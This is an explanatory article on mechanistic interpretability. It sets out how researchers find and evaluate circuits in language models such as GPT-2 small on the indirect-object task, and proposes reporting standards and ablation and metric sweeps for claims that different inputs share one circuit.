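# Reporting standards for claims that different inputs use the same circuit

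## What a circuit is and what it means for inputs to share one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. Researchers nearly always find a circuit on one narrow set of inputs. A same-circuit claim is a claim that the model handles a new group of inputs with the circuit it uses on a group already studied. If the claim is true, what people learned by testing the old group might carry over to the new one, which would be useful because nobody can test every input a language model will receive.

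### The model as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The network's layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks) transform the information at each position separately. Every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Because the outputs are added together, a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 directly, without going through any component in between.

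A model can be drawn as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads that is often studied in this literature. Researchers also use other nodes, such as single neurons, separate token positions, or "features", which are directions in the model's internal activity that a second network learns to pick out. The choice of nodes can change whether two circuits count as matching.

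The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. One simple way to solve it is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference over all the sentences was 3.56.

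Wang and colleagues traced most of this to 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and where. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. A few other classes of head support these or work against them. The team chose to describe the circuit only at the level of attention heads. Knocking out all the MLP blocks after the first layer destroys the behaviour, but the team left the role of those blocks to later work.

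### How researchers find a circuit

Wang's team worked largely by hand, backwards from the logits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote down the routine that such studies had in common and automated its most laborious part. Applied to IOI with edges as the unit, a typical version runs like this:

1. Write prompts in pairs. The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with the second "John" changed to, say, "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as the next word.
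2. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations, meaning the values that each component outputs.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but send the corrupted value along one edge and let everything downstream compute as usual. This is activation patching.
4. Score the edge by how far the output moved. If $L$ is the chosen metric and $e$ the edge, the score is $|L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(e = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}})|$, where "do" marks a value that the researcher has set by force.
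5. Repeat for every edge and average each edge's score over many prompt pairs.
6. Keep the edges that score above a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and drop any that no longer connect input to output. What remains is the circuit.

Three algorithms for finding circuits recur in the literature. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, works from output to input, temporarily removing each edge and deleting it permanently if the output changes by less than a threshold $\tau$. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the edge scores at once by multiplying the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of the metric. EAP therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, while exact patching needs a run per edge. EAP-IG,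 from Hanna and colleagues, averages that gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, because an important edge can have a gradient of zero at a single point.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components activation patching finds, because patching picks up only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel's country paired with one about Joe Biden's. This pair will expose components that handle the person, but not a component that makes the answer a country, since both answers are countries. A circuit is therefore always specific to a contrast between prompts, and two studies of "the same task" that use different corruptions may be looking for different circuits.

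*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats an edge's score on one prompt pair as a random variable. The average score over a dataset estimates the expected value, and a selection rule uses these estimates to choose which edges form the circuit. The circuit therefore depends on the pipeline as well as the model, and small changes at any step can produce a rather different circuit.

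### Ablation baselines and metrics

Ablating a component means replacing its activity with an uninformative value to see how much worse the model performs. The replacement value is called the ablation baseline. The definitions below follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024).

| Ablation baseline | What replaces the component's activity |
|---|---|
| Zero | The value 0 |
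| Mean | The component's average over a reference set of prompts |
| Resample | Its activity on another prompt, drawn at random from the set |
| Counterfactual | Its activity on a matched corrupted prompt |
| Optimal | A fitted constant, the one that keeps the ablated model's loss lowest |

These values differ in what they remove and what they put in. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, the arrival of false or incoherent information that disrupts later components. Zero ablation can cause spoofing because later layers may depend on a component's typical output as a roughly constant offset, so replacing it with zero can do damage that has little to do with the task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the fitted constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, which suggests that most of the damage from zero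 ablation was due to spoofing.

Replacing an activation with its mean over a set of reference prompts removes the information that varies across those prompts and keeps what stays constant. Wang's team averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, to preserve the grammar while removing information about the repeated name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the baseline partly defines the task, since it determines which information the circuit receives without having to compute it.

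The metric is the score that says how much of the behaviour survives. Four are common:

- Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one.
- Probability difference does the same with probabilities, often summed over several right and several wrong answers.
- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer comes out on top, by however thin a margin.
- KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from that of the intact model. It is zero when the two are identical, and it needs no right answer at all.

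### Faithfulness, sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the full model's output when the rest of the model is ablated. Hanna and colleagues normalise this as $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score on the metric, $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts, and $b'$ is the full model's score on corrupted prompts, which lack the key information. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's score on clean prompts, and 0 means it only matches the score on corrupted ones. Wang's team compared logit differences directly. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and their circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit retained 87%.

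High faithfulness is evidence of sufficiency, meaning that the circuit can produce the behaviour without help. Necessity is a separate matter. To test it, researchers ablate the circuit itself, leave the rest of the model alone, and check whether the behaviour breaks. (Terms wander somewhat between papers. Some authors reserve "faithfulness" for KL divergence and use "sufficiency" for the circuit's accuracy.)

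A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, because models contain redundant components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, had taken over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to logic gates. If a behaviour needs A *or* B, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. If it needs A *and* B, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. The "or" case is the harder one for same-circuit claims, because a discovery algorithm that favours small circuits tends to keep one redundant component and discard the other, and may not keep the same one each time.

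### Four readings of "the same circuit"

Suppose someone reports that a model handles two groups of inputs with the same circuit. The sentence could mean any of the following.

- *Same parts.* Discovery, run separately on each group, selects the same components or edges. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items that the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either: 1 for identical circuits, 0 for disjoint ones.
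- *Shared sufficiency.* One subgraph, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the model's behaviour on both groups. A transfer test checks this by running the circuit from one group on the other.
- *Interchangeable states.* An internal state from a run on one group does the same job in a run on the other. The test is an interchange intervention, which copies the state across and compares the resulting output with the one that the claim predicts.
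- *Same algorithm.* The model goes through the same steps on both groups, perhaps with different parts.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first three as structural, functional and representational. They are easy to confuse, and a small invented model can show the errors that result.

The model does the Mary-and-John task with three parts. A detector finds the repeated name, and two copiers, R1 and R2, read the detector's output and each raise the logit of the other name. The input groups are sentences about shops and sentences about schools. R1 adds 3 to the logit difference on shop sentences and 2 on school sentences, while R2 adds 2 on shop sentences and 3 on school sentences. A researcher keeps every part whose removal lowers the logit difference by more than 2.5. Removing the detector lowers it by the full 5 in both groups. The shop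 circuit is therefore the detector and R1, and the school circuit is the detector and R2. They share one of three parts, a Jaccard index of one third, so the same-circuit claim looks weak when judged by the circuits' parts.

When the shop circuit runs on school sentences with R2 ablated to zero, the right name still has the higher logit, but by 2 instead of the full model's 5. The shop circuit has perfect accuracy on both groups, but it recovers only 60% of the logit difference on its own group and 40% on the other. Even shared sufficiency therefore depends on the metric. The detector writes the same thing in both cases, and the algorithm does not change.

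Two groups of inputs can also use the same parts without having interchangeable states. Suppose the model has a single copier, so that discovery returns the same two parts for both groups and those parts suffice for both. Suppose also that the detector writes the *position* of the repeated name on shop sentences and the *name itself* on school sentences, and that the copier responds to either signal. Now consider what happens if we insert into the shop sentence about Mary and John the detector's state from a school sentence in which Anna comes first and is repeated. If the two states did the same job, the copier would skip the first name and output "John". Instead, the inserted state suppresses "Anna", which does not occur in the shop sentence, so it favors neither "Mary" nor "John". Whether the two groups share an algorithm depends on how finely one describes it. They do if the algorithm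 is "output the name that occurs once", but not if it is "skip the marked position", which fits only the shop sentences. This is plausible, since Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small write both kinds of signal, one for the repeated name and one for its position.

Two published studies found circuits with different edges but drew different conclusions about whether the mechanism was the same. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found circuits for single sentences in a subject–verb agreement task and compared them across templates. The templates fell into two families whose circuits shared almost no edges, and Wu's team concluded that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words in a copying task were. Their circuits also had different edges,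 but largely worked on each other's inputs and had interchangeable internal states, so they concluded that there was one mechanism. Both conclusions may be right, since the studies varied different things. However, the second study shows that a difference in edges is not enough to establish a difference in mechanism, and much of the first study's evidence is edge overlap.

Most people have the same-algorithm reading in mind, and it is the hardest to test. Shared parts do not establish that two inputs use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found heavy overlap in heads and MLP blocks between tasks as different as addition and question answering. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one circuit can support several interpretations of what it computes, and one interpretation can fit several circuits.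 It therefore compares whole families of implementations and counts two interpretations as equivalent only if their families are equivalent. If the parts are allowed to differ, a same-algorithm claim also needs a criterion for which parts correspond. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) lists candidate criteria, including a component's function, its position in the network and its relations to other components. The paper discusses separately trained models, but matching parts is no easier within a single model.

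### What the claim could buy

Researchers hope that circuits can predict how a model behaves on inputs they haven't tested. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that how consistently a model applies one circuit across subtasks can predict how well it performs on longer or differently structured problems.

The most direct evidence comes from de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each model, they took the top 1% of MLP units on the digit problems as the numeric circuit and measured its overlap with the circuit for each worded format. The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.145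 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the Italian trend was not statistically significant.

Those overlaps are low in absolute terms, and with 13 models the correlations are rough. When a worded problem barely engaged the numeric circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. When the problem did engage the circuit, the answer was more likely to be right but far from certain. Low engagement is therefore a good warning of failure, but someone who wants to skip further testing, perhaps as part of a safety argument, would need a stronger guarantee of success than engagement provides. De Varda and colleagues add that they know which units the formats share but cannot say what those units compute, so they have evidence about parts but none about the algorithm.

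### What to settle before measuring

Researchers have so much freedom in choosing a method and defining their terms that they can support almost any claim if they measure first and decide afterwards. They therefore have to make four choices before measuring.

The two input groups need definitions precise enough that another person could sort a new prompt into one, the other or neither. "IOI sentences" is too vague. Wang and colleagues inserted a remark that Mary had a good day between the two halves of the sentence, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A human reader would still recognise the task, so the claimant should say in advance whether such prompts belong to the group.

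The claimant must then choose a reading of "the same" and a unit (heads, edges, neurons or features, with or without token positions). The last choice, which people most often leave out, is what result would refute the claim. For IOI, the claim might be that GPT-2 small handles sentences with rare names using the circuit found on sentences with common names, where both sets of sentences come from the same 15 templates. The reading is shared sufficiency, and the unit is the attention head at a given token position. The claim fails if the common-name circuit, with all other heads mean-ablated over three-name prompts, recovers less than 80% of the full model's logit difference on the rare-name sentences. The 80% threshold is invented for this example. Stating the threshold and the ablation method lets readers dispute them.

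## Sweeping ablation baselines, metrics and thresholds

The example claim about rare names relies on one ablation baseline (the mean over three-name prompts), one metric and one threshold. Another careful researcher might have used activity from a single three-name prompt as the baseline, or counted correct answers instead of measuring logit differences, and might have reached the opposite verdict. A sweep repeats the analysis under many specifications to show how often other choices would reverse the verdict. A specification is one complete set of method choices: discovery method, ablation baseline, metric, threshold, prompts and random seed.

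Psychologists have varied their analysis choices systematically for about a decade, under the names multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) include only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. In circuit research, theoretical justification is the hardest criterion to meet, because changing a setting often changes what the circuit has to do.

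### How far one circuit's score can move

Miller and colleagues rescored circuits that others had published. They describe an ablation by six choices: the granularity of the graph (heads, neurons or features), what is ablated (nodes, edges or whole paths), the replacement value, the token positions, the direction (destroying the signal in a clean run or restoring it in a corrupted one), and whether the ablation is applied to the circuit or to everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

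The main test case was the IOI circuit. Wang's team had obtained a score of 87% for it by ablating the nodes outside the circuit at specific token positions, replacing their activity with a mean over three-name prompts. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Using activity from another three-name prompt instead of the mean gave lower scores, though the drop was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, not just those the circuit specifies, also lowered the score. Scores for some combinations fell below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name above the right one, while others exceeded 100%, meaning that it separated the two names more widely than the whole model does. Ablating edges at specific positions, which comes closest to what Wang's team believed about the circuit, gave a median score well over 100%.

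The result also depends on whether percentages are taken before or after averaging. Wang's team averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took a percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher figures. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 3. The totals are 6 and 5, so the first method gives 83%. The second method averages 200% and 60% to get 130%. On a few real prompts the percentage reached tens of thousands, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

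Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation setting is the correct one, using a model whose algorithm they knew. The model was made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Its program reports, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". The edge from the input to the model's one working attention head carries nothing useful except position. Zero ablation destroys the positional information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation preserves it, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge can be left out. Conmy and colleagues had run discovery with resample ablation, compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and concluded that their algorithms missed part of the true circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same baseline for both, all three algorithms recovered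 the circuit perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to IOI. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all. If they only want to know how the model picks between two names, they should use mean ablation, with the mean taken over prompts that all call for a name.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, rescored the published IOI circuit and got a faithfulness of 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation. They used different prompts and a different normalisation, so the 0.956 does not correct the 87%. Mean ablation does not always give the highest score, however. They also tested two circuits that ACDC had found at different thresholds on Docstring, a task in which a small attention-only model fills in the next argument name in Python documentation.

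| Docstring circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |

A researcher who picks the threshold by faithfulness will keep the 52-edge circuit under mean ablation and think the 129-edge circuit poor, but will keep the 129-edge circuit under either of the other baselines. Most people with limited time would sweep thresholds at one fixed baseline, which cannot show that the choice depends on the baseline.

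### What each choice tests

Ablating nodes tests whether a set of components suffices when those components can communicate freely, while ablating edges applies the much stricter test of whether the listed connections suffice. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared a test that kept only the edges ACDC had selected with one that kept every outgoing edge of each component that sends a circuit edge. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim about edges therefore needs an edge test. Node ablation is the right test for a claim about heads, as in the rare-name example, because edge ablation would test something the claimant never asserted.

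The same applies to token positions. If the circuit's description names positions, the test should use them. If it doesn't, the researcher should keep or drop each edge at all positions together, as Bayat Makou's team did, and make no claim about where in the sentence the circuit operates.

The ablation baseline determines what information the circuit still receives from the ablated components. Zero ablation removes all of it, including the constant offsets that later layers rely on. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main experiments but repeated them with mean ablation as a check. Mean and resample ablation both preserve what the reference prompts have in common, but resampling also introduces specific wrong information. Miller and colleagues showed the difference by testing whether Pythia-2.8B, a mid-sized open model, could identify which of three sports an athlete plays. With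 the whole model mean-ablated, it was right about 33% of the time, which is chance. With the whole model resampled from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement activity pointed to the wrong sport. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the circuit can work without prompt-specific information from the rest of the model, while resampling tests whether it can work when the rest of the model supplies wrong information. Both belong in nearly every sweep, and zero ablation is better used as an additional stress test than given equal weight.

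A circuit is specific to a contrast between prompts, so the corrupted prompts worth sweeping remove the same information in different ways. For example, three-name prompts can use different draws of names, or can either keep or change the place and the object. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example of a change that goes too far. If the corruption replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the circuit has to distinguish the right name from a random name instead of from the other name in the sentence.

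For metrics, Mueller's team separate two aims that people often confuse under the word "faithfulness". One is to find the parts that help the model do the task, and the other is to find every part that affects its behaviour, including parts that do harm. If $f_k$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, they measure the two as

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f_k\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f_k|\,dk.$$

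A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) is better, while the ideal CMD (circuit–model distance) is 0. A circuit that outperforms the full model therefore has a higher CPR but a worse CMD than one that matches it. A same-circuit claim is about how the model behaves, including its mistakes, so it needs a metric like CMD that measures how closely the circuit matches the model.

Zhang and colleagues split the IOI prompts by whether GPT-2 small gets them right. Under mean ablation, the published circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Because the model errs on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, the low agreement on those prompts barely affects an average over all of them. Logit difference and KL divergence are both defensible metrics for a sweep, and agreement with the model on the prompts it gets wrong is a useful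 third. Accuracy alone is too weak because it ignores the margin.

The threshold matters mostly because it affects circuit size. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values of ACDC's threshold between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-6}$ on a control set of mixed word frequencies, chose one per model, and applied it to every frequency band, so that separate tuning could not create differences between bands. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two or three, but their transfer results by at most 5.5 percentage points. Mueller and colleagues cut each ranking of edges at ten fixed fractions, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and score every cut, so they don't have to pick a threshold. Fixed fractions are better when the sweep also varies the metric, because a threshold of 0.01 in KL divergence isn't comparable to one of 0.01 in logit difference.

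Exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG all estimate the effect of removing one edge at a time, so where they differ, at least one of them is estimating badly. ACDC and methods that train a mask over all the edges together consider each edge given which other edges have been removed, so they can legitimately keep a different member of a redundant pair. The quality of a method also varies by setting. EAP-IG had the best average in Mueller's benchmark, but on Bayat Makou's copying task, in models above 160 million parameters, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. A sweep should therefore include a method only if its circuit works on the input group where the researcher found it.

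Some combinations should stay out of the grid altogether:

- *Optimal ablation inside ACDC or EAP.* The best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit, so the search would have to refit them for every candidate.
- *Counterfactual ablation without a matched prompt.* It needs a corrupted partner that lines up with the original token by token, and for many kinds of text nobody can write one.
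- *Logit difference without a natural wrong answer.* The researcher then has to invent a rival, and the score depends on the invention. KL divergence has no such problem.
- *Duplicates.* With only two candidate names, "accuracy" and "the logit difference is above zero" are the same metric. Including both gives one opinion two votes.

Results are harder to interpret when a circuit is evaluated with a different ablation baseline from the one used to discover it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) finds heads with a method that breaks activity down relative to a mean, so it treats zero ablation purely as a robustness check. This caution was justified because, under zero ablation in a Llama model, a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" scored high on faithfulness, even though removing those heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. A mismatched test can still expose a fragile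 circuit, but its result should be given less weight than the others.

### Optimal ablation as a standard baseline

Li and Janson hoped to remove the ablation baseline from the list of free choices. If $M(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ held at the value $a$, their fitted constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big),$$

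where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as KL divergence. Their argument that this choice is canonical takes a few lines. Zero, mean and resample ablation all put in a value that is independent of the current input. The expected damage from any such method is an average of the damage done by particular constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Optimal ablation therefore does the least damage that is possible while still removing all information about the input. Any extra damage under another of these methods must come from misleading the later layers.

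The evidence from GPT-2 small is fairly strong. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuit of 1,000 edges under each baseline. The loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. They also compared Wang's hand-built circuit with the best circuits their algorithm could find. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than Wang's. Under the other baselines, circuits with fewer edges than Wang's had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because people who understood the mechanism built the manual circuit. That reasoning depends on the manual circuit being close to right, which is less certain given its poor record on the model's errors.

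Later work has not adopted optimal ablation as the standard. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP did about as well with optimal as with mean ablation, and worse than with counterfactual ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.30 with optimal, 0.29 with mean and 0.03 with counterfactual ablation. But they scored every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which they acknowledge favours circuits found that way. The apparent disadvantage did not appear in a model they trained to contain a known IOI circuit, where the chance that EAP ranked a true edge above a false one was 0.77 with optimal, 0.78 with mean and 0.73 with counterfactual ablation. Compute is a more serious obstacle. Mueller's team found the full method intractable on larger models, and fitted the constants once in advance instead of together with the circuit.

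Another weakness, which Zhang and colleagues found, is that the published IOI circuit reproduced only 10.0% of the model's errors with optimal ablation, compared with 15.2% with mean ablation and 40.6% with resample ablation. A likely reason is that the model gets about 99% of the prompts used to fit the constants right, so the best constants are those that help it choose the right name.

Same-circuit claims face a further difficulty because the constant, though independent of the individual input, depends on the input group. Someone who fits constants on common-name sentences and reuses them for rare-name sentences may blame the circuit for a shift in what the rest of the model normally outputs. Refitting them on the rare names gives the ablated parts another opportunity to improve performance. Both tests are reasonable, but they may disagree. Optimal ablation is canonical only for a given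 set of inputs and a given loss, so it is best to treat it as one more level in the sweep and to run it both ways where resources allow.

### A grid of 15,840 specifications

The largest sweep of this kind is a pre-registered study of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, published in August 2026. It was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions. The study set out to measure whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would file the same statement. It crossed seven method choices, taking every option from a published implementation. A fixed program, with no language model involved, then turned each circuit into a structured statement covering the circuit's layer band and size class.

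Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. The other 52% were excluded by a rule set in advance or failed to run, which happened only with one of the software library's seven discovery objectives. The losses were uneven, so some metrics account for more of the remaining specifications than others.

The main result is a flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different statements. If a fraction $p_c$ of the specifications lead to statement $c$, the flip rate is $1-\sum_c p_c^2$. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the most common statement accounted for only 41.1% of the specifications. The metric had more influence than any other pre-registered choice, but the flip rate was still 59.4% with the metric fixed. The median Jaccard index between two circuits was 4%, and agreement between circuits on which individual prompts they got right was barely above chance. The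 statement failed the study's own test for inclusion in a regulatory filing.

Differences in circuit size explain much of these alarming numbers. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 10,000-edge one has a Jaccard index of only 10/10,000, or 0.001, because the index for two circuits cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. The study gives the number of specifications at each size, which is enough to calculate this ceiling for every pair. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, so the median overlap could not have exceeded 5% even if every smaller circuit had been contained in every larger one. The reported 4% is therefore almost no evidence about whether the analysts found different mechanisms, and it does not justify the study's description of the circuits as "near-disjoint".

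Circuit size also inflates the flip rate. Because the statement mentions the size class, two circuits in different classes give different statements even when one contains the other. About 79% of pairs compared circuits of different sizes, and by the published counts those pairs produced about 92% of the flips. The study reports that size distorted several of its pooled figures. With size removed from the statement and held fixed, the flip rate drops to 27.1%.

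The lower figure leaves out as much as the higher one. Here are the rates at each circuit size, next to the rates for random circuits with the same number of edges.

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
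| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

No row is close to the average disagreement rate of 27%. At 2,000 edges and below, two specifications that give circuits of equal size disagree about 45% of the time. At 5,000 edges and above they never disagree, but neither do random circuits of those sizes, so the agreement is uninformative. Any large enough set of edges from GPT-2 small leads to the same conclusion. Up to 200 edges, discovered circuits agree with one another more than random ones do, which suggests that discovery detects something real about the model. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits agree more, probably because large random samples all spread through the layers in much the same way, while discovery methods concentrate on different places.

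Among small and medium circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate is still nearly one half. That is a problem for anyone who planned to report a single specification, and it is consistent with Méloux and colleagues' finding that circuits are unstable under nearly every source of variation they tried. Researchers should not quote the 73.2% as a measure of how often analysts find different mechanisms.

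The study covers one model, one task and one way of turning circuits into statements, and a vaguer statement would flip less often. Its author planned a replication on Pythia-160m, with 924 combinations and success criteria set in advance, but had run none of it when the paper came out. The flip rate isn't necessarily a lower bound, although the paper calls it one because the software lacked optimal ablation. Adding the missing specifications would lower the rate if most of them led to the most common statement.

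Researchers should compare circuits at matched size, especially across input groups. If a method ranks edges, this means taking the same number of top edges from each ranking, at several sizes. ACDC doesn't rank edges, so researchers have to adjust its threshold until the circuits are about the same size. In Bayat Makou's experiments, using one threshold for all frequency bands produced systematically larger circuits for rare words, so part of the difference in edges between bands was a difference in size.

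### Whether specifications need to agree

Miller's results suggest an objection to any flip rate. If the circuit has to perform a different task under zero ablation than under mean ablation, there is no reason to expect the same result from both, and it is a mistake to count a difference as unreliability.

Psychologists have already debated which analytic choices to vary together. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) divide these choices into those whose options are practically equivalent, those where some options are better justified or measure a different effect, and those where nobody knows which applies. They argue that only equivalent options belong in the same multiverse, and they quote Simonsohn's team, who wrote that analyses with different control variables give "different answers to different questions". Five yes-or-no choices give 32 specifications,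 and if one option is clearly better for each choice, only one of the 32 is fully justified. The median of that multiverse then mostly reflects analyses that should not have been run.

The objection is valid and applies to the pre-registered study, which pooled choices of both kinds, but it helps claimants only if they state the conditions of their claim. "GPT-2 small uses the same circuit for rare names" mentions no baseline or metric, so a reader will take it to hold under any reasonable test, and a failure under one such test counts against it. If the claimant writes instead that the common-name circuit suffices when the other heads are set to their average three-name activity, a failure under zero ablation no longer contradicts the claim, but the claim is narrower.

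The objection also doesn't apply to choices that leave the question unchanged. Nobody thinks that the random seed, the number of gradient steps in EAP-IG or the number of prompts used to compute a mean changes what the circuit is supposed to do. But Miller's team found that computing the mean over more prompts raises the IOI circuit's faithfulness score.

Researchers claiming a shared circuit should classify their analysis choices before running any experiments. They should pool results across seeds, reference-set sizes and discovery methods that estimate the same quantity, and report one flip rate for the pool. They should report results separately for baselines, kinds of corruption and metrics with different aims, because an average across them has no clear meaning. If it's unclear how to classify a choice, such as circuit size, they should report results for each level separately and treat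 them as exploratory.

### Sweeping on a small budget

Full grids take a lot of compute. Three baselines, three metrics, five sizes, three discovery methods and three seeds make 405 specifications for each input group. The extraction pipeline of Bayat Makou and colleagues took about 736 GPU-hours with a single discovery method, and they say the compute required limited how many thresholds and repeat draws they could explore.

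Most of the saving comes from separating discovery from evaluation. Scoring an existing circuit under a new baseline or metric takes only forward passes (optimal ablation, which needs fitting, is the exception), and cutting an existing ranking at a new size costs nothing. A cheap sweep can go in this order:

1. Declare one main specification, and find the circuit with it on the old input group.
2. Keep that circuit and score it on both groups under every admissible baseline and metric. If the verdict already changes here, the claim needs narrowing before anyone spends more.
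3. Cross baselines with sizes in full, since the Docstring results show that these two interact. With three baselines and five sizes this takes 15 specifications but only three rankings.
4. Change the metric, the discovery method and the seed one at a time from the main specification. With three levels each, that adds six more.
5. Draw some specifications at random from the rest of the grid, to catch interactions that the earlier steps miss.

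If 20 settings drawn at random from the grid all support the claim, then with 95% confidence no more than about 14% of the grid contradicts it, since $1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$. With ten draws, this bound rises to about 26%.

A claim often holds under some specifications in the sweep and fails under others. Which specifications fail, and by how much, matters more than how many fail. If the threshold is 80%, for example, a circuit that recovers 81% under one specification and 79% under another passes the first and fails the second, but the difference is too small to matter. *Assessing the Robustness of Mediation Analysis Results Using Multiverse Analysis* similarly advises psychologists to look at effect sizes instead of counting significant results.

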